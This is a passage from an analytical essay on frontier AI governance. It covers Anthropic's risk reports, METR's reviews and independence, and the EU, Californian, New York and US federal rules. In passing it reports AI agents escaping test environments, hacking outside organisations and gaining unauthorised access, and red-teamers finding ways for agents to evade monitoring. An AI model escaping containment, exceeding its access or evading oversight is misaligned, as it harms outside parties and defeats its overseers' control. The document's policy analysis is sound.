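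Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and to the rules for Risk Reports. The conditional promise to delay is not on the list, so its wording appears to be still in force.

### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 also added commitments. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, such as keeping central records of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public. It also promises a risk report every three to six months, which must explain how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. In certain circumstances, outside experts must review the report. In February, Anthropic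 said its models did not yet require outside review, though it was already running trial reviews.

The August report contained information that Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards. Anthropic released its first models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. Comparing policy texts could not have revealed this gap. It still existed in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible and that it had activated the safeguards the previous May.

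Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company also disclosed that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run unmonitored. He had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because they disclosed so much new information.

Anthropic thus made its failures easier to detect but promised less about what it would do when its safeguards fell short. The added information may outweigh the weaker promise if people use it. A risk report can help a legislature write a better law or a customer choose a supplier. If nobody acts on the reports, the public has only a fuller description of the risk in place of a promise to pause. Anthropic also writes the reports itself, so their value depends on its candour and on the outsiders who check them.

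### What outside reviewers can see

Anthropic chooses its own outside reviewers and has mainly chosen METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The two organizations' work on risk reports began with a trial in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR.

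In later reviews, METR often criticized the evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR wrote that, from the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

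*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from very low to low. The three METR researchers thought that low was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

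This agreement is less reassuring than it might seem. If the models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enough harm, that reason weakens with each more capable model.

The terms of the review were poor. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their text or stop them from publishing it. To its credit, Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments. But reviewers who know that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked.

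Anthropic had announced better terms five days earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company laptops, space in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish, but it can still require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and details of its models' design. Anthropic also decides what falls into those categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

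The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

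METR's access had improved, but readers could check less of its reasoning. In October, the reviewers had seen little beyond Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had redacted nothing. In November they saw far more, but the public had to take much of it on trust. Some of this is unavoidable, since a company will not show outsiders its most valuable secrets if they can publish them. But it means the reviewer's independence matters much more, because readers cannot check the evidence themselves if the reviewer is biased.

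### How independent the reviewers are

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thought that METR had too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had over it.

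The objection about staff may lose some force with time, because METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, a list of its publications. The objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the largest banks. But Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably end the invitation, while a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

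METR's published work gives some evidence on whether these ties have affected its judgement. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which a reviewer trying to please the company would be unlikely to do. But it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four reviews of the company's risk reports that it published in 2026. The earliest, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), followed the same pattern, agreeing that the risk was very low but doubting several of the supporting claims. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low each time. However, the record doesn't show whether METR would report a high risk, because no such case has come up yet.

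Even a fully independent reviewer would struggle to know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of auditing and verifying was premature. There are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model was trained to do well on such tests. Cotra wanted companies to publish more of the evidence so that researchers could develop standards instead of relying on judgements they cannot inspect. The November redactions are an example of her concern.

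Reviewers who use different methods get results that can't be compared, and repeating a test may require the model's weights. The software around a model can make it outperform a stronger one, and reviewers who test only the model can miss this effect.

But reviewers can find some faults without settled standards. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which did not require a theory of misalignment. Until methods improve, outside reviewers can probably do more to expose weak arguments than to certify that a model is safe.

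### What happens after a bad review

Unlike the bodies that monitor GDPR codes, METR has no power to act against a company it finds at fault. When it criticised the February report, it expected Anthropic to correct the public version and prepared an updated review to cover the changes. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic faced no penalty for this.

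A more serious disagreement followed in November. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic writes the threshold, can revise it, and judges whether its models have crossed it, whereas in a binding system someone outside the company would make that judgment. METR can only publish its opinion, which appeared almost four months after 15 July.

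Companies are more likely to act on a review when it finds a specific fault they can fix. METR's publications include a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The testers found several new ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI says that it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. It had an obvious interest in fixing this after one of its models had hacked another company. A finding that it should delay a profitable release would be a harder test of whether it acts on reviews.

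Developers also decide whether to face a review at all. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies had no right to approve publication. xAI, the developer that published no account of its revisions, did not take part. Voluntary review therefore produces the most criticism of the companies that allow the most access, which gives a company that wants to avoid bad publicity a reason to keep reviewers out. Six companies promised the White House that they would use external auditors, which could reduce the problem, at least if the auditors publish what they find.

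Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including their funding, access and independence. If a government paid the evaluators and guaranteed their access, Anthropic could no longer remove them at will, which would answer Gyges's strongest objection. Someone would still need the power to act on their findings.

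## The laws that stand behind the promises of AI developers

Authorities in the European Union and California can already penalise a developer that fails to meet safety requirements, and New York will be able to from January 2027. The US federal government relies on a review that developers can decline.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
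| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None |
| Enforcer | The European Commission's AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general | None |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | None |

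### The EU's AI Act and its code

The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model could cause large-scale harm, the company must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank. The act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the AI Office can add models trained with less computation.

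Legislators worded these duties broadly and left the details to a code of practice. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes how thirteen scientists led the drafting, which took eleven months and involved more than 1,000 participants. The AI Office published the code in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security builds on the commitments companies made in Seoul, and the framework it requires mirrors the ones OpenAI and Anthropic had already written. But the chapter is more specific about what companies must test, when they must do so and how they must record the results.

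According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must define its own measurable tiers of risk and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find qualified experts. CSIS reports that industry objected to this requirement as going beyond the act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

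A signatory that changes its framework must record its reasons and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, so the AI Office can see changes that the company barely mentions in public. Many companies have made such changes. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

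### What signing is worth

Signing the code is voluntary and does not protect a company from fines. But the AI Office will take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Companies that do not sign have to show in some other way that they comply.

The reward for signing resembles the one for joining a GDPR code, but it should be worth more because the AI Office watches only a few dozen companies, while data protection authorities watch millions. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. If it has a 5% chance of receiving the maximum fine each year, and signing would cut the fine by a quarter, signing saves it an average of €15 million a year.

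OpenAI and Mistral were among the first to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The act applies to both companies anyway, so Meta has to convince the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. That could be difficult now that Meta's framework lets it deploy "high"-risk models with safeguards, because the AI Office can decide whether those safeguards satisfy the law.

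### If the code proves inadequate

Article 56 of the act requires the Commission to check regularly whether the code covers the act's duties and achieves its aims, and to publish its assessment. The article also lets the Commission set common rules for all providers if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The Commission would do this through an implementing act, which goes to a committee of member states instead of to Parliament and the Council.

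This would be quicker than passing a new law, which the Commission needed for both cars and phone chargers. But Article 56 is vague about when the Commission can act, with no equivalent of Germany's 72% quota, and it does not require the Commission to act at all. The Commission also endorsed the code in August 2025, after its own AI Office had organised the drafting, so if it acted, it would have to admit that it had been wrong or that the code had since become outdated.

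Even if the Commission never uses this power, it can enforce the act's duties directly, just as data protection authorities can enforce the GDPR when a code under it fails.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the act in July 2026 but kept this fallback. Previously, the Commission shared the task of reviewing the code with the AI Board, which represents the member states. The new wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives the assessment to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

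The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's responsibilities. With some exceptions, the Office is now the only authority that supervises AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot. It can inspect these developers and recover its costs from those that break the rules.

### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, fine companies and order them to reduce risks. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No authority had such a power over Anthropic in April 2026, when the company gave its Mythos model only to vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS points out that another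 developer might have released such a model to everyone.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received them. The questions covered security, outside evaluation, copyright, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

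*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

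The investigation may fail on a legal point. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers argue that the act therefore does not cover accidents during testing. But Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce risks that may stem from their "development" as well as from their sale and use. If the lawyers are right, the EU can recall a model from the market but has little power over one that escapes from a laboratory. A developer could also keep its most dangerous model for internal use and stay largely outside the act.

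Staffing is another constraint. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office but does not specify an amount. The office has some outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts, who met on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

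The Commission had not announced any fines under these rules by early December. This is hardly surprising after four months, but it means nobody yet knows how strictly the AI Office will interpret the act.

### A California law that enforces the developer's own text

SB 53 covers developers above its revenue threshold only if they train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

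The main weakness of California's law is that it enforces promises the developer writes and may rewrite. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that could shut down a power grid without human help, and its newest model can do so. If the company releases the model anyway, it risks a fine of $1 million. If it first changes the promise to "release with safeguards", it can probably release the model legally, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Nobody in the state government has to approve the justification. The company might release the model before the public learns that the promise has changed, though a court could decide that the old version applies until the company publishes the new one.

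The same company would have a harder time in Europe. If it had signed the code, it would have to send the AI Office its new framework within five business days. More importantly, the AI Office could find that the release breached the duty to reduce large-scale risks, even if that framework allowed it.

California's approach is still better than leaving frameworks entirely voluntary. A large developer can weaken its framework but cannot scrap it. A company that rewrites a promise just before it becomes inconvenient must publish its reason, which journalists and competitors can examine. The state also learns about serious incidents that a company might prefer to keep quiet.

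SB 53 has had little visible effect on enforcement so far. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on older state law on unfair business practices and nuisance, which lets a court order a company to change its conduct.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models in the state, required outside evaluations, and protected whistleblowers. The final version omits all three provisions and covers the same large developers as SB 53.

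New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. Suppose a developer discovers on a Monday that its model has broken into a hospital's computers, with no immediate danger to patients. The developer would have to report this to New York by Thursday, but could wait until Tuesday of the week after next to report it to California.

CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on later bills. Once California had chosen to require disclosure, legislators elsewhere found it easier to copy its text than to defend stricter rules against industry opposition. Illinois is an exception. Its SB 315, approved in 2026, requires outside evaluation and penalises evaluators who fail in their duties. CSIS worries that this could discourage small research groups from doing evaluations. If it did, the work would probably go to larger firms that can bear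 the legal risk but may know less about AI.

### A voluntary federal review

Mythos also alarmed the White House. Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said in the spring of 2026 that the administration was considering a process in which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". Executive Order 14409, issued in June, was much weaker. It invites developers to give the government access to an unreleased model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

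The order also offers no legal protection to companies that take part, as BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for American industries, so it has an interest in recommending that kind of independent oversight. But it is right that a review does little to hold a company to account without a standard the company has to meet.

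Developers may cooperate anyway, because the government has other ways to hurt them. On 12 June it used export controls, without needing a new AI law, to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. By the end of June, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all had agreements that let a federal centre test their models before release.

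Consumer law may also help enforce these promises. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that made unsupported claims about their AI products. If a developer told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls when it had never hired one, the commission could presumably treat this as deception. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment have therefore taken on some legal risk, although the accord has no penalties.

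### Bills in Congress and the fight over state laws

On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation could cost more than the maximum fine under SB 53 by the fifth day, and $22.5 million after three months. The Senate did not pass the bill that month.

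The administration has put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light federal law that would override, or pre-empt, state AI laws.

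Pre-emption could weaken voluntary commitments as well as state laws. Suppose five states each have a 20% chance of passing a strict law, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one will do so is about 67%. If only Congress can act, and has a 10% chance of passing such a law, developers have much less to fear. Under Segerson and Miceli's model, they would then accept only much cheaper promises. (States often copy each other, so the real chance would be lower than 67%.)

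But developers who dislike following many different state laws may support a federal law that replaces them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of such a law in June 2026. Their Great American AI Act would adopt the main elements of the state laws, add independent verification, and block state laws on AI development for three years. Whether this is a good trade depends on how strong the federal duties are and what happens after the three years.

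Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the prospects for a stricter law. But Trump can veto any bill, and Congress can override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each house, so supporters will probably need his agreement or many Republican votes. They could offer pre-emption of state laws, which Trump wants, in return for making compulsory the audits that many developers have already promised. The resulting law could be stronger than SB 53, but it could also stop states from going further, as Illinois has done.

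### Two voluntary frameworks that were meant to harden

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, compared two earlier American frameworks, on cybersecurity and consumer privacy, to see what might become of Executive Order 14409. The cybersecurity framework became compulsory for federal agencies, but the privacy framework never became law.

The cybersecurity framework began with an executive order in 2013. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published it the next year as voluntary guidance for private companies that run critical infrastructure. Each federal agency already had an official responsible for its computer security and an inspector general who audited that security every year. In 2016 the government reorganised these audits around the framework, so agencies had to think about their security in its terms before anyone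 required them to use it.

The requirement came in 2017, and agencies had 90 days to report how they were managing their risks and applying the framework. Those that did poorly could lose part of their technology budgets. The framework then spread to companies through government contracts. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, gave organisations that followed the framework or a similar standard a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. Like Germany's protection for websites, these state laws rewarded companies for following a standard without forcing them to.

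The Obama administration published its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code of seven rights, in 2012, and Obama said he would work with Congress to turn them into law. A draft bill followed in 2015. Industry thought it would hold back innovation, while consumer groups objected that it had loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored it.

Liu's explanation is that the government could impose the cybersecurity framework on agencies and contractors it already controlled. It did not control Facebook or Google, so it needed Congress to pass the privacy rules. AI may be more like cybersecurity, because the government buys a lot of it. Officials could require any developer that sells to federal agencies to publish a framework or admit an auditor.

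The government could plausibly use its purchasing power to enforce these promises, but that power has limits. Suppose a developer earns 2% of its revenue from government contracts, and a new condition in them would delay every major release by a month. If the delay would cost 5% of revenue, the developer would be better off giving up the contracts. The government may also be reluctant to turn away the best model on the market, especially for defence. A cheap condition, such as an annual audit, is more likely to work than one that slows developers down.

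The government made the cybersecurity framework compulsory for agencies, but it remains voluntary for most of the private companies NIST wrote it for. The government imposed this requirement without first finding that a voluntary version had failed. Liu shows that organisations adopted the framework, but not that they suffered fewer attacks as a result, which would be the better test of success.

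### Where these laws came from

None of the AI laws followed from a formal finding that developers had broken their promises. EU legislators added general-purpose models to the draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared, and the act became law before the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul for publishing safety frameworks. Companies' existing policies shaped the act's code of practice, but their failures to follow those policies did not lead to the act itself.

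SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He then commissioned a group of experts, who recommended transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers in a June 2025 report. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 that July but removed it before the final vote, so developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

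CSIS found the same pattern across the states. Modest bills that mirrored what leading companies already did became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Anthropic itself published a proposed framework for legislators. The laws that passed probably change little at the companies whose practices they copy, except that those companies can no longer abandon the practices altogether. They matter more for large developers that had no safety framework. But California still doesn't require one from a company with less than $500 million in revenue, even if the company promised one in Seoul.

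A critical 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. CSIS cites this and similar findings to argue for binding rules. But the laws in California and New York leave out the provisions that would have done most to address such problems, which are compulsory outside evaluation and a ban on releasing models that are too dangerous.

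Governments responded more to events than to reviews. Mythos led to the federal order, and the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their models hacked other organisations. The EU could demand answers within weeks of the hacks because its legislators had set the enforcement date two years earlier. The White House had no comparable law to use, and it responded that September with the Joint Commitment.

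## Whether the earlier record carries over to frontier AI

The older promises dealt with problems such as factory waste, car exhaust and drinks containers. A missed target did limited damage, and governments had years to respond. Frontier AI differs in ways that mostly make the arrangement harder to run. The one clear exception is that there are far fewer firms to watch. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks and six signed the Joint Commitment, whereas King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry covered about 1,500 firms and European data protection authorities supervise millions. Each developer also makes its own promise, so an industry average can't conceal one firm's failure, as it could for Volkswagen.

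Results are harder to measure for frontier AI. German officials could count refillable bottles, and a laboratory could measure a car's carbon dioxide, even if the car emitted more on the road. Reviewers cannot count catastrophes that have not happened, so they rely on tests of what models can do, which become less useful as models improve. In August 2026 Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, partly because its models had outgrown its best tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report. Reviewers can still reliably check whether a company took a specific action by a certain date.

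Evidence about frontier AI is also harder for outsiders to get. The German testers needed only ordinary user accounts to discover that Twitter was leaving illegal posts up, and King and Lenox used emissions figures that factories had to report by law. Most of the evidence about a frontier model is inside the company. After assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

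The threat of law is more credible in some places than in others. The European car makers feared a Parliament that had talked of a 90-gram limit, whereas the American president promised not to limit the country's AI developers. The EU's AI Office can now order a developer to withdraw a model, but American authorities still largely lack that power.

The EU's limit applied to cars sold in the EU, so car makers could not escape it by building their cars elsewhere. An AI developer that wants European customers is in much the same position. But it can train and test its most dangerous models outside Europe, and an accident there could still reach European computers. If it publishes a model's weights, no authority can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

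The biggest difference is how much harm can occur before a review comes out. In 2008, ACEA's new cars emitted 12 grams per kilometre more than it had promised. The harm from those extra emissions built up slowly, and later cuts could offset some of it. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the damage could occur within weeks. Anthropic's August report covered the company's models as of 15 July, and METR's two reviews of it appeared 97 and 113 days after that date. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which the report did not cover.

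Most of these conditions are less favourable for AI, so the earlier failures are a better guide to frontier AI than the earlier successes. The voluntary agreement on a common phone charger, for instance, worked partly because most companies had little to lose by adopting one.

### From promise to binding rule

The table shows how long it took for a binding rule to follow each promise. It leaves out German youth protection and the GDPR, where the law came first, and Responsible Care, which faced no particular threat of law. It includes the German drinks quota, although that was not strictly a promise.

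| Promise or quota | Binding rule | Years, roughly | What became binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| German social networks, 2015 | NetzDG, 2017 | 2 | Deadlines for deleting illegal posts |
| EU disinformation code, 2018 | Audits, 2025 | 7 | Yearly checks of commitments that platforms choose |
| German drinks containers, 1991 | Deposit, 2003 | 12 | A deposit on single-use containers |
| European cars, 1998 | First limits, 2012 | 14 | An average of 130 grams per kilometre |
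| Phone chargers, 2009 | Common socket, 2024 | 15 | USB-C |
| AI safety frameworks, 2023 | SB 53, 2026 | 2 | Publishing a framework and following it |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dates its first version to 19 September 2023. SB 53 took effect two years and three months later, on 1 January 2026. That gap is about as short as the shortest among the older cases.

But SB 53 imposes a much weaker duty than the car law did. A car law like SB 53 would have let each manufacturer publish its own target and then required the manufacturer to meet it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for laws that go further than California's and New York's by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators. The EU's duty to reduce large-scale risks is closer to the car law, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it almost three years after the first framework. Neither SB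 53 nor the EU law was a response to broken promises, so their timing is weak evidence of how quickly a broken promise would lead to a law.

Two years is also a long time in this industry. At OpenAI's recent rate of three major releases in about four months, a developer would make about 20 releases between the first framework and SB 53. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as it did last year. If it keeps up that pace, it will make as much progress in the next 27 months as it would have made in four and a half years at last year's pace.

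### Waiting for a disaster

In 1911 a dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, collapsed and killed 78 people. The state then passed its first dam safety law. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford pointed out that if the dam had killed everyone on Earth, nobody would have been left to improve the rules. If breaking an AI safety commitment could cause irreversible harm, it looks reckless to wait for that to happen before passing a law.

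However, a trigger can be based on a missed procedure rather than on harm. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) describes a government agency that could act if a developer had not published a required risk report or outside evaluation, or if the evaluator had lacked independence, time or access. The agency could seek to bar the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the fault. The framework limits the agency's power by not letting it act on its own assessment of the risk.

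This answers only part of the objection. A company that skips its safety tests is probably more dangerous than one that runs them, but a company can file every report on time and still release a model with dangers that nobody has found. Anthropic's agency could also act on a significant risk of catastrophe, but only if the developer or the outside evaluator found the risk and reported it.

*SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Dario Amodei, who has compared AI models to aircraft and argued that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards. Approval before release is the better method for harms that cannot be reversed, provided that the tests are good enough to support it. Voluntary commitments with a review date are better suited to harms that a government can still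 correct.

### Whether enforcement makes firms promise less

Companies may promise less if they expect enforcement, though the older cases seem to conflict. Online platforms cut their commitments under the EU's disinformation code by 31% before the audits began, while the carmakers' association ACEA roughly doubled its offer after the Commission threatened a law.

The car makers faced a law if they promised too little, while the platforms faced audits of whatever they promised and could reduce that risk by promising less.

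SB 53 puts AI developers in the platforms' position. The month after the law took effect, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause. The timing is weak evidence that SB 53 prompted a response like the platforms', because Anthropic had already dropped a broader version of the promise before the law existed.

Legislators can set a minimum that every company has to meet, as the EU's AI Act does, so that no developer can reduce its duties to a few vague intentions. Developers can still drop promises that go beyond the minimum, so it has to include the most important safeguards.

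### Whether an early law fixes weak standards

Another objection is that a law passed too early may preserve weak rules. Legislators removed SB 53's yearly audit, which would have given an independent auditor access to any material it reasonably needed and given the attorney general the results. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. Other states then copied much of the weaker text.

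Wildeford proposed trying rules out voluntarily first. He argued that airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and that these practices later became the basis of federal regulation. He contrasted this with the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law under which full environmental reviews can take more than four or five years and delay clean energy. He also noted that courts often judge whether a company was careless by looking at what similar companies do. A voluntary practice can therefore gain some legal force before any legislature acts.

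In a June progress report on its voluntary reviews of four AI developers, METR (2026) concluded that periodic assessments of a whole company were much more promising for judging misalignment than assessments of a single model at its public release. The usual practice at the time was to assess each model at release, so an earlier law might well have required the less promising method.

A trial can also become an excuse for delay. Business groups that opposed an earlier auditing bill in California argued that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". Few auditors will enter the business until companies have to hire them, so this argument could hold indefinitely. Wildeford himself doubted that there would be enough time for AI to follow the usual path from voluntary practice to law, which aviation had decades to complete. A law could set a date for a practice under trial to become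 compulsory, and the legislature could change the details before then if the trial goes badly.

### Private overseers and protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a system much like German youth protection. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards for AI developers. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for damages over harm that others caused by misusing its models.

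If a criminal used a certified developer's model to write a virus that shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the model instead escaped from the developer's own tests and attacked the hospital by itself, the hospital could still sue the developer. The protection would therefore not have covered OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face.

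Ball compared AI to electricity and telephones, whose suppliers do not generally pay for their customers' crimes. He also argued that lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards, because judges and juries would write the rules without special expertise and only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims.

The German record, particularly on films and games, gives some reason to think that legal protection would persuade firms to join. But a mistake would do much more harm under Ball's plan. Children may see a violent film an hour too early if a German self-regulator is too lenient, whereas a hospital may lose its claim against the only party that could afford to pay if a private AI overseer is. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million.

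Germany also found it hard to supervise the self-regulators, and eventually gave the KJM milder remedies than withdrawing recognition. Ball's commission could investigate an overseer, but its main penalty would be to revoke the overseer's licence. Every developer the overseer had certified would then lose its protection.

Ball intends this as a safeguard, because it gives developers a reason to avoid lenient overseers. Whether it works depends on how likely the commission is to use it. Suppose a lenient overseer saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing the protection would cost it $400 million. The lenient overseer is cheaper unless the chance of losing the protection is above 5% a year. If the commission is reluctant to punish developers for another company's disaster, the chance may well stay below that.

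Annual audits are also infrequent for this industry. A developer that released a major model every 40 days would release about nine between audits.

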